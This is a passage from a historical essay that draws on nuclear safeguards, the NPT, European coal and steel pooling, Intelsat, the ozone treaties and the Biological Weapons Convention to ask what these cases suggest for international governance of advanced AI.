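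Historians are more divided about the Americans. Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it. They say Baruch and his team would accept only a deal that required no substantial American compromise, and cite the historian Shane Maddock, who thinks Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years, so they saw little urgency. The United States was demobilising its army, and the bomb was its main counter to the Soviet forces in Europe.

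Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. They think better diplomacy would not have saved it, though very different circumstances might have. Vladislav Zubok, a historian they cite, speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

If they are right, sovereignty was only part of the obstacle. Stalin objected to foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and to rules made by a majority he could not control. But his government also feared that inspectors would help an enemy choose targets, and the Americans feared a hidden Soviet bomb. This distrust would have remained even if neither government had cared about its legal independence. The American offer shows that a state may propose to give up a good deal of sovereignty when it expects to write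 the rules and disarm last.

When the plan failed, the chance to set up controls while there were few bombs to count was lost. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. A later article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) argues that Washington could not have hidden a significant number of bombs when its stock was so small. Once the arsenals reached the thousands, a small counting error could conceal enough weapons to matter. The episode is now a standard precedent for proposals to control AI, though *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers mostly treat it as a warning.

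### Inspection by consent

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower put a smaller proposal to the General Assembly, in a speech known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would store and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. No government would have to give up its bombs, stop making them or hand over its mines. Eisenhower hoped the contributions would gradually draw material away from weapons, but his plan did not depend on this happening.

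The IAEA began work in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because supplier countries preferred to sell directly to their customers. Its lasting function was safeguards, in which inspectors check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards grew in three steps, and states had to agree to be inspected at each one.

| Step | What inspectors could see | Who or what was exempt |
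|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, 1957 | Material, equipment and plants that a state obtained through the agency or placed under its safeguards | Everything else, including all weapons programmes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | In principle, all nuclear material in peaceful use in states without nuclear weapons; in practice, mainly what those states declared | The five recognised nuclear powers, and any state that did not join |
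| Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | Also uranium mines, research without nuclear material, factories making enrichment equipment, and environmental samples | States that decline to conclude one; the five nuclear powers can limit what theirs covers |

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, is a bargain between two classes of state. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no date for disarmament and creates no body to enforce it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

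The 1946 dispute was over whether control or disarmament should come first. The NPT puts control first for most states and leaves disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states for later. States without nuclear weapons had reasons to accept these unequal terms. Inspection assured each that its neighbours were not building a bomb, and membership helped it buy reactors and fuel.

Safeguards under the NPT work much like an audit. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with each plant's records, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. The IAEA uses as its benchmark the amount from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the agency's governing board finds that a state has broken its agreement, the board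 reports the violation to the Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions under the UN Charter. That decision belongs to the Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

An audit can show that a state's declaration is accurate without showing that it is complete. That weakness received little attention until 1991.

### Iraq: a crisis that strengthened inspections

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since its early days, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council required it, as a condition of the ceasefire, to reveal and give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors could then go wherever they chose, and they found a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections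 had not covered.

The discovery led to two reforms. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at places a state had not declared, a formal power it already had but had hardly used. In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which widened both the information that states must provide and the places inspectors can visit. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, and as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which may reveal unreported enrichment.

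Here a crisis clearly moved governments to adopt stronger rules, because it showed that checking declared material was not enough. Even so, the reform took six years and remained within the treaty phase. The intrusive searches in Iraq rested on a binding Security Council order against a defeated state, but the protocol that came out of them binds only the states that accept it.

About 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt do not. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped both times during disputes over its nuclear programme. Inspectors therefore lost the access the protocol gave them when other governments most wanted them to have it.

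### North Korea: the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold undeclared waste. North Korea refused the request, which was the first serious test of the special inspection power that the IAEA's board had reaffirmed after Iraq.

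In March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other members and the Security Council, but it needs nobody's permission. The Council passed a resolution calling on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

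In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. The arrangement broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, claiming that it had already served all but one day of the required notice ten years earlier. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme only after it tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

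The right to withdraw lets a state use its membership to acquire reactors and trained engineers, then leave when it is ready to build a weapon. Inspection still has some value because expelling inspectors warns other governments, but those governments must be willing to act. They did not agree on a response between North Korea's announced withdrawal in January 2003 and its first nuclear test in October 2006. NPT members have since discussed making a departing state return equipment it obtained under the treaty, but have not adopted a binding rule. A treaty without an exit might have attracted fewer members, since states were being asked to renounce the most powerful weapon there is.

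The UN sanctions on North Korea have since become less secure. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The sanctions are still in force, but the Security Council no longer has its own investigators.

### New START and the NPT in 2026

For decades the American and Russian governments counted their warheads themselves under bilateral treaties; the IAEA does not count them. The last of these treaties was New START, which took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side inspected the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers. The limit did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage.

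The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no new treaty ready to replace it. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments did not make the offer a binding agreement before the treaty expired. The offer also had no provision for inspectors to return. Such a pledge belongs to the informal phase, so governments moved backwards through the sequence reformers expect.

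The expiry also weakened the bargain in the NPT, because it removed the only treaty limits on the two largest arsenals. NPT members scheduled their 2026 review conference for 27 April to 22 May in New York. These conferences work by consensus, so one government can block a final document, and the previous two, in 2015 and 2022, ended without one. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada would not accept a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The treaty continues even without a final document, because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

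### A ban without the nuclear powers

States without nuclear weapons, frustrated by the slow pace of disarmament, wrote their own treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and had 74 members by late 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member.

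A majority of states could therefore create a new rule without the great powers, but could not apply it to them. The treaty's supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less respectable and eventually put pressure on the states that have them. Its critics say that it changes nothing for the states whose weapons create the danger, and that its inspection rules are weak. Members without nuclear weapons must keep whatever safeguards they already had, but the treaty does not require them to adopt the Additional Protocol.

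Baruch and Gromyko disagreed over whether disarmament or international control should come first, and the treaty allows two sequences. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its weapons and then join, after which an international authority verifies the destruction. Or it can join first, take its weapons out of service immediately and destroy them under an agreed plan, within the ten-year limit set by members. The members have not yet designated the authority that would verify disarmament. Their first review conference is due to open in New York on 30 November 2026.

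## Coal and steel, satellites and ozone: where states did accept limits

States with nuclear weapons have accepted limits only in treaties they could leave, and none has let an outside body decide how many weapons it may own. Governments have gone further in other fields. In 1951 six European states gave a joint authority power over their coal and steel industries. In 1971 the United States agreed to give up its majority vote in the organisation that ran the world's main communications satellites. Members of the ozone treaty agreed that a large enough majority could tighten the rules for all of them. Governments moved in steps each time, but they were helped by conditions that may not exist for weapons or AI.

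### Coal and steel under one authority

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Jean Monnet, head of France's economic planning office, had drafted the plan with a few colleagues. Armies depended on coal and steel, and Schuman argued that pooling them would make another war between France and Germany materially impossible. The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* (1950) shows that the High Authority's decisions were to bind the member countries from the start. In the version published by the Robert Schuman Foundation, governments would appoint independent people to run the Authority, with equal representation, and its decisions would be open to appeal.

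The French government therefore reversed the order most reformers expect, asking other states to accept a supranational body in principle before negotiating the details. Britain, which had recently nationalised its coal mines, refused to commit in advance and stayed out. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and it came into force in July 1952.

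The High Authority had nine members and decided by majority. The summary *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty* lists its tasks as supervising the market, enforcing competition rules and keeping prices transparent. To do this, it could issue decisions binding in every respect, fine companies, and tax coal and steel production at up to 1% of its value without asking governments. A state that disagreed could go to a new Court of Justice, but it could not veto the decision.

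The rules took effect in phases. During a five-year transition, Belgian mines received subsidies, paid for partly by a levy on more efficient German and Dutch mines, and Italy kept some tariffs on steel. Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, the High Authority chose the date from which some of its powers over investment would apply. Governments had already accepted the Authority when the adjustment began, and could not reconsider its existence at each step.

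West Germany gave up less than it seemed to, because the occupying powers still capped its steel output and, since 1949, an international authority had decided how much of the Ruhr's coal and steel it had to export. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer saw the High Authority as a way to replace foreign control with control that Germans shared. France gave up more legal freedom, but its steelworks needed Ruhr coal, and it could see that the occupation controls would not last. The United States wanted German industry to recover, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson had asked Schuman to bring a policy on Germany to a meeting in May 1950. France had to act soon if it wanted to exchange its temporary advantage for a permanent say over German coal and steel.

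The Authority's powers were weakest when an industry was in trouble. It could set production quotas in a "manifest crisis", but only if a council of national ministers agreed. The ministers refused its request in 1959, when cheap oil and imported coal left mines with unsold stocks. They agreed to quotas for steel in 1980, after the European Commission had taken over the Authority's work. The treaty expired in 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term, and coal and steel came under the general rules of the European Union.

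Coal and steel were unusually easy to supervise because nobody can hide a coalfield or a steelworks. Money could compensate those who lost out from the common market. The six governments did not rely on the High Authority for their survival, because the United States and its allies were defending western Europe. A body controlling weapons or the most capable AI systems would lack at least some of these advantages.

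### The army that the French parliament rejected

The six governments that had pooled their coal and steel also tried to pool their armies. The Korean War began in June 1950, and the United States soon asked its allies to let West Germany rearm. France, which had been under German occupation six years earlier, did not want a German national army. In October its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers but leave them without a separate national command. On 27 May 1952 the six signed a treaty creating a European Defence Community. It was to have a common budget, common uniforms and a nine-member commissariat, and its troops would serve under NATO's supreme commander.

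West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ratified the treaty. Successive French governments delayed the vote because they feared losing it. In December 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy if the plan failed, but the threat did not produce a majority. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended debate and killed the treaty, and its opponents sang the *Marseillaise*.

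Sovereignty was part of the reason. The Gaullists, followers of General Charles de Gaulle, objected to merging France's army into a body that France did not control. The treaty would also have restricted its members' freedom to make nuclear weapons, when some French officials wanted to keep that option open. The Communists opposed it because it would strengthen the western alliance against the Soviet Union, and the Socialists were split. Many deputies feared having German soldiers again, even in a European army.

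By the end of December 1954 the same Assembly had approved agreements that gave West Germany a national army inside NATO, which Pleven had set out to prevent. This suggests that fear of Germany was not decisive by itself. This time France kept its own army, Britain promised to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The British promise made German rearmament less alarming, so the change does not prove that sovereignty alone had blocked the earlier treaty. But it does show that French deputies preferred accepting a German army to giving up command of French troops.

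Armies differed from coal in several ways that mattered to the vote:

- France and West Germany had both produced coal and steel in 1950, and each wanted something from the other's industry. Only France had an army to merge. West Germany had none and stood to gain one.
- A mistake in the coal market might close a mine, and a subsidy could soften the blow. A mistake in a common army might lose a war, and no payment afterwards could make up for it.
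- There was an alternative for armies. NATO already had a joint command, and West Germany could join it without the other members giving up their own forces.
- The sense of emergency had faded. Stalin died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea stopped that July, more than a year before the vote.

The defence treaty is not a fair test of whether success in one field builds trust for a harder one, because Pleven announced his plan before governments had signed the coal and steel treaty, and the High Authority had been at work for only two years when the Assembly voted. The six returned to economics, and in 1957 they signed treaties that created a common market and a joint agency for civilian nuclear energy but did not cover their armies.

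### A satellite system that the United States controlled at first

Governments were much quicker to agree on communications satellites, largely because one country had nearly all the technology. In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company charged with building a worldwide system with other countries. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by a research organisation that studies advanced AI, the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private system that would serve mainly rich countries.

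Washington chose to negotiate with a small group of European countries, plus Canada, Japan and Australia. It kept the talks out of the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to ask for one vote per state. The European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and decided to bargain for the best terms they could get.

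In August 1964 the first governments signed interim agreements for a joint satellite system, which became known as Intelsat. The agreements tied each member's vote to its share of the investment, which the negotiators had based on estimates of telephone traffic. HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the text printed for the British Parliament, lists 61.0% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%. COMSAT managed the system under a committee of the larger investors.

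The American share would fall as more countries joined, but later members could hold at most 17% between them, leaving at least 83% for the founders. The United States could therefore never drop below 0.83 × 61.0%, or about 50.6%, and would always be able to block a decision.

The United States, the largest member, could not always force a decision through. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the choice of satellite, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 points from other members. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0, a total of 8.5, so at first the United States also needed some European support. For a few urgent matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee was still deadlocked after sixty days. The United States and those three allies then had exactly enough votes to outvote the Europeans. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

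In return for accepting these terms, the other members got a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The permanent agreements were to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to help decide general policy. The interim agreements had no expiry date. Under HMSO's text, they would stay in force until permanent ones replaced them, so if the talks failed, the United States would keep its majority.

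### Why the United States accepted a smaller vote

The conference opened in February 1969. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation and chaired the conference, recalls that the first American chairman hoped to finish in a single meeting. The talks took 27 months. Membership had grown to 69 countries by the time they began, and most wanted an international organisation to replace one that the United States dominated. The breakthrough came in 1970, when the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a compromise.

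The permanent INTELSAT agreements opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. Their text is in *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981).

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| American vote | 61.0% at first, never below about 50.6% | Tied to use of the system, never above 40% |
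| Major decisions | The American vote plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some matters after sixty days | At least four governors with two thirds of the vote, or all governors but three |
| What the United States needed to block one | Its own vote | Its own vote and those of at least three other governors |
| One state, one vote | Nowhere | In an assembly of all member governments |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a six-year transition |
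| Regional satellite systems | Not part of the plan | Possible, after Intelsat gives a non-binding opinion |

The entry on blocking follows from the two ways of passing a decision. One required two thirds of the vote, and the other required all the governors except three to agree, whatever the size of their votes. With 40% of the vote, the United States could block the first alone, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second. It therefore no longer had the veto it once held.

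The United States could have blocked the permanent agreements by refusing to join, because it held more than half of the investment. The agreements could take effect only after two thirds of the members had joined, and those members had to hold two thirds of the investment.

The American government expected from the start that it would have to make concessions later. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written during preparations for the interim talks, observed that American bargaining power might well be greatest in the system's early years, when the country had a monopoly on rockets and communication technology. Forethought concludes that Washington traded later influence for speed and early control. The United States had settled much of what it wanted to control before it gave up its majority. The most important decisions, especially what kind of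 satellite to use, came first, and the United States got the high-orbit satellites it preferred. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent in 1969.

Its share was also falling. COMSAT's managers saw that American use of the system would grow more slowly than all other countries' combined, so a 40% cap brought forward a loss they already expected. In return, the company kept a management contract for six years, with the prospect of more work afterwards, and its investment was safe. Washburn recalls that COMSAT's chairman, General James McCormack, took the change almost as a personal defeat, but says others in the company saw it as a natural development. Washburn negotiated the settlement himself, so he had reason to present it as orderly, but the numbers support his explanation.

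The hardest dispute was over separate regional systems, which several European governments wanted and the United States opposed. Under the compromise, Intelsat would assess whether a proposed system would cause it significant economic harm, but its members could ignore the finding. The United States had more leverage outside the treaty, because European governments still needed American rockets. In a diplomatic record published by the US State Department, an American official told a European minister that the United States would guarantee a launch if Intelsat made no negative finding, but could not promise one in advance if it did. The United States later launched the Franco-German *Symphonie* satellites only on condition that they were not used commercially, which strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane.

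Other features of the case are harder to reproduce. The United States needed partners, since a telephone satellite is little use without ground stations in other countries, and each new member made the system more valuable to the rest. Armed forces had their own satellites, so a smaller vote in Intelsat did not put American security at risk. The United States also expected its lead to shrink. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan for an AI project modelled on Intelsat, but Forethought's earlier history of Intelsat acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make the same trade if its dominance in AI were growing.

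### From a treaty without cuts to binding limits on CFCs

The ozone agreements come closest of the three cases to the sequence reformers usually describe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean electronics. The United States, Canada and some Nordic countries restricted them in spray cans in the late 1970s, but other producing countries doubted that stronger measures were necessary.

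The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was a framework treaty whose members promised to cooperate on research, exchange information and take appropriate measures, but it did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The discovery made the danger more vivid, but the danger was still disputed when governments met in Montreal in September 1987, because researchers had not yet shown what caused the hole.

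The Montreal Protocol, which came into force in January 1989, froze the production and use of the main CFCs and required richer countries to halve both by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs per person had ten extra years to comply. Governments had agreed on the protocol only two and a half years after the framework treaty.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates implied that the United States would gain from making the protocol's cuts even if no other country did. The agency expected the protocol to cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. These totals are uncertain because they cover a long period and depend on the value placed on each life, but the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the conclusion did not depend on precise numbers. The temptation to free-ride was therefore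 much weaker than it is with greenhouse gases.

The industry was also concentrated, with a few chemical companies making most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes, and it did not want to face strict American rules while its European competitors faced none. After scientists linked CFCs to Antarctic ozone loss, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

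### Trade limits, a fund and a vote that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, later, stop exporting CFCs to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt only if it showed that it met the protocol's requirements. Each country that joined shrank the market open to non-members, which gave the remaining countries more reason to join. The restrictions also stopped companies from moving production to countries without controls.

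Trade limits alone did not persuade China and India, the largest developing countries, to join. Both expected their people to buy many more refrigerators, and they did not see why they should pay extra for new chemicals when richer countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the members agreed in London to set up a Multilateral Fund to cover the additional cost of switching. The American government had opposed a new fund because it did not want a precedent for climate talks, but it gave way shortly before the meeting. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. The fund resolved their main objection, which was about who would pay, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

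Control of the fund was part of the bargain. Its executive committee has seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can force through a spending decision on their own.

The protocol also lets its members tighten the limits on a chemical already on the list by voting to "adjust" its schedule, without asking each parliament to ratify the change. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, and the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. Under the 1987 rules, the two thirds also had to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the listed chemicals. Since the London revision, they have had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of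 the others.

Suppose 150 members vote, 100 of them developing countries and 50 richer ones. A proposal with 110 votes passes the two-thirds mark of 100, but if 90 of those votes come from developing countries and 20 from richer ones, it fails because 20 is less than half of 50. Neither group can impose costs on the other, but no single state has a veto.

This makes the protocol partly supranational, but the power is narrow. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, and a member can leave after four years by giving one year's notice. In practice, members have made adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a large state would react to losing a vote. The rule may still have helped, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has a reason to compromise.

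The members soon used the procedure. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010. The first agreement, though modest, had given companies a reason to look for substitutes. The later changes came as the science grew firmer and companies found that substitutes cost less than they had feared.

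### What the ozone agreements achieved

All UN members now belong to the Montreal Protocol, and with the European Union and a few others it has 198 parties. According to the UN Environment Programme, they have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. According to a scientific assessment that UN bodies published in January 2023, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American government scientists ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. Weather changes the hole's size from year to year, so the long decline of chlorine in the atmosphere is better evidence of recovery than one year's small hole. The Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, its largest so far.

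Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members added them to the protocol through the Kigali Amendment, which more than 160 parties have ratified. HFCs do little harm to ozone, so the members were addressing a different problem, global warming, through a body they trusted.

The protocol has also survived a serious breach. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, whose production should have been close to zero, had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal plants, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. Scientists discovered the breach without needing access to Chinese factories, although it took them several years to notice and locate it.

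That kind of detection is among the features least likely to carry over. A CFC leak leaves a trace in the air of other countries, but a laboratory growing a pathogen or a data centre training an AI model may leave none. CFCs also offered no military advantage, so governments could give them up without worrying that a rival had kept some. Trade limits might work to some extent for AI, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. But DuPont could sell another refrigerant, whereas no AI developer yet has a substitute that matches the most capable systems and is known to be free of their dangers.

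## Biological risk: a weapons ban without inspectors and a pandemic treaty after COVID-19

A biological weapons programme is harder to detect than secret CFC production, because it can use the same tanks, strains and staff as a vaccine plant. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating a body to verify compliance, and they have argued about adding one since the 1990s. After COVID-19, they set out to write a binding treaty on pandemics. In late November 2026, the weapons ban still had no inspectors, and no government could yet sign the pandemic treaty.

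### Why the ban has no inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of biological weapons but not their possession. In the late 1960s Britain proposed a separate treaty to ban the weapons themselves, because talks that also covered chemical weapons were making little progress. President Richard Nixon helped in November 1969 by giving up the American biological arsenal. His advisers thought the weapons unreliable, and the United States could deter an attack with nuclear ones. The Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

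Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A vaccine laboratory may keep a culture of anthrax but a weapons plant may not, so an inspector who found one would have to work out what it was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have avoided this problem for uranium by banning national mines.

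The Soviet government would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, and the American government did not insist. American officials doubted that inspectors could find a small secret programme. They had already decided to give up biological weapons, so they gave up little by signing a treaty they could not check. Britain's draft had provided for the UN to investigate alleged attacks, but the American and Soviet negotiators left this out of their joint text.

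The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. No member did so until October 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. That complaint failed for lack of support, but a permanent member could also block a well-founded one.

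### What the secret Soviet programme showed

The Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme soon after signing the ban. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but other governments had no right to visit the plant, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Researchers who then mapped the victims found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

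Other governments learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from defectors. The first important defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, headed a Biopreparat institute and reached Britain in 1989. In 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites. The teams saw some civilian facilities, but the governments never agreed on terms for visiting military ones, and the visits ended within a few years.

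Supporters of inspections could later point out that a founding member had broken the ban for almost two decades without any formal procedure exposing it. Sceptics could answer that a government willing to deceive on that scale would also deceive inspectors. The programme's size favours the supporters, because dozens of sites are harder to disguise from regular visitors than a single laboratory. But advances in biology have since made it possible to do more in a smaller space.

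### Six years of talks on a protocol

Members first agreed in 1986 to exchange voluntary yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many never sent one. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to write a binding protocol. The group began work in January 1995, and by the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

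Under this text, each state would declare its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its larger vaccine plants and certain other sites. A new international organisation would visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random, and ask about anything unclear. If a member suspected a breach, it could request an investigation at any site, declared or not, and the organisation's executive council would decide whether to allow it.

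On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not make it acceptable. He gave three main reasons, and supporters of the protocol had an answer to each.

| American reason | Explanation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful effectiveness | Most of the equipment has peaceful uses, and a cheat could clean a plant before inspectors arrived. A visit that found nothing would give false reassurance. | Inspectors need not catch every cheat. The risk of a visit would force a cheat to falsify records and coach staff, which makes a large programme costlier and riskier. |
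| Commercial secrets | Visitors could learn how a company makes its products. A stolen microbe may be all a rival needs to copy one. | The host could cover equipment, withhold data and refuse samples. Chemical companies already accepted inspections on similar terms. |
| Defence work | Declarations and visits could reveal which diseases American defences could not stop. | Secret defence work is what other states most need reassurance about, because from outside it can look like preparation for an attack. |

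The reply on effectiveness is only partly convincing. Random visits to declared sites would have done little against small laboratories that a state never declared, and investigating one would have required a suspicion and the council's permission. But American negotiators had pressed for narrower declarations and fewer visits during the talks, so the United States was partly objecting to weaknesses it had helped create.

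The concern about defence work was real. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects, including one that copied a Soviet germ bomblet and another that built a small production plant from commercially available parts. Officials said the projects were meant to help them understand the threat. A foreign inspector who came across either project would have had trouble confirming that.

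Sovereignty only partly explains the American refusal. In 1997 the United States had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends international inspectors into military sites and private factories, although Congress attached conditions to protect American secrets. Washington was therefore willing to admit foreign inspectors when it thought it would gain enough in return, but it judged that biological inspections would reveal a good deal about the United States and little about a country determined to cheat.

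The United States' refusal was enough to end the talks because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025), one of Richard Guthrie's reports from BWC meetings, says that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States and could have done so under a different decision rule. In December 2001 the American delegation asked members to end the group's mandate. They declined, so the mandate still formally exists, although the group has not met since 2001.

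The anthrax crisis of 2001 did not change the American position either. That autumn, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. The government responded by spending far more on biodefence, which gave it more secret work to protect. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, so even a protocol that worked well between states might not have stopped the attack.

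### The working group of 2022

In December 2022, in the tenth month of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members agreed to discuss verification again. They created a working group on seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice, help for poorer members and the BWC's institutions. The American government welcomed the group as a step forward in a statement that EIN Presswire reposted as *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. The group's mandate allowed for "possible legally-binding measures" and called for the work to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It also kept the consensus rule that had ended the earlier talks.

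The main proposal on verification is to set up another group. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chairman suggested an open-ended group to study on-site visits, compulsory declarations, investigations of alleged breaches and a possible permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. Its proposals would have to respect national security and intellectual property, which were the United States' concerns in 2001.

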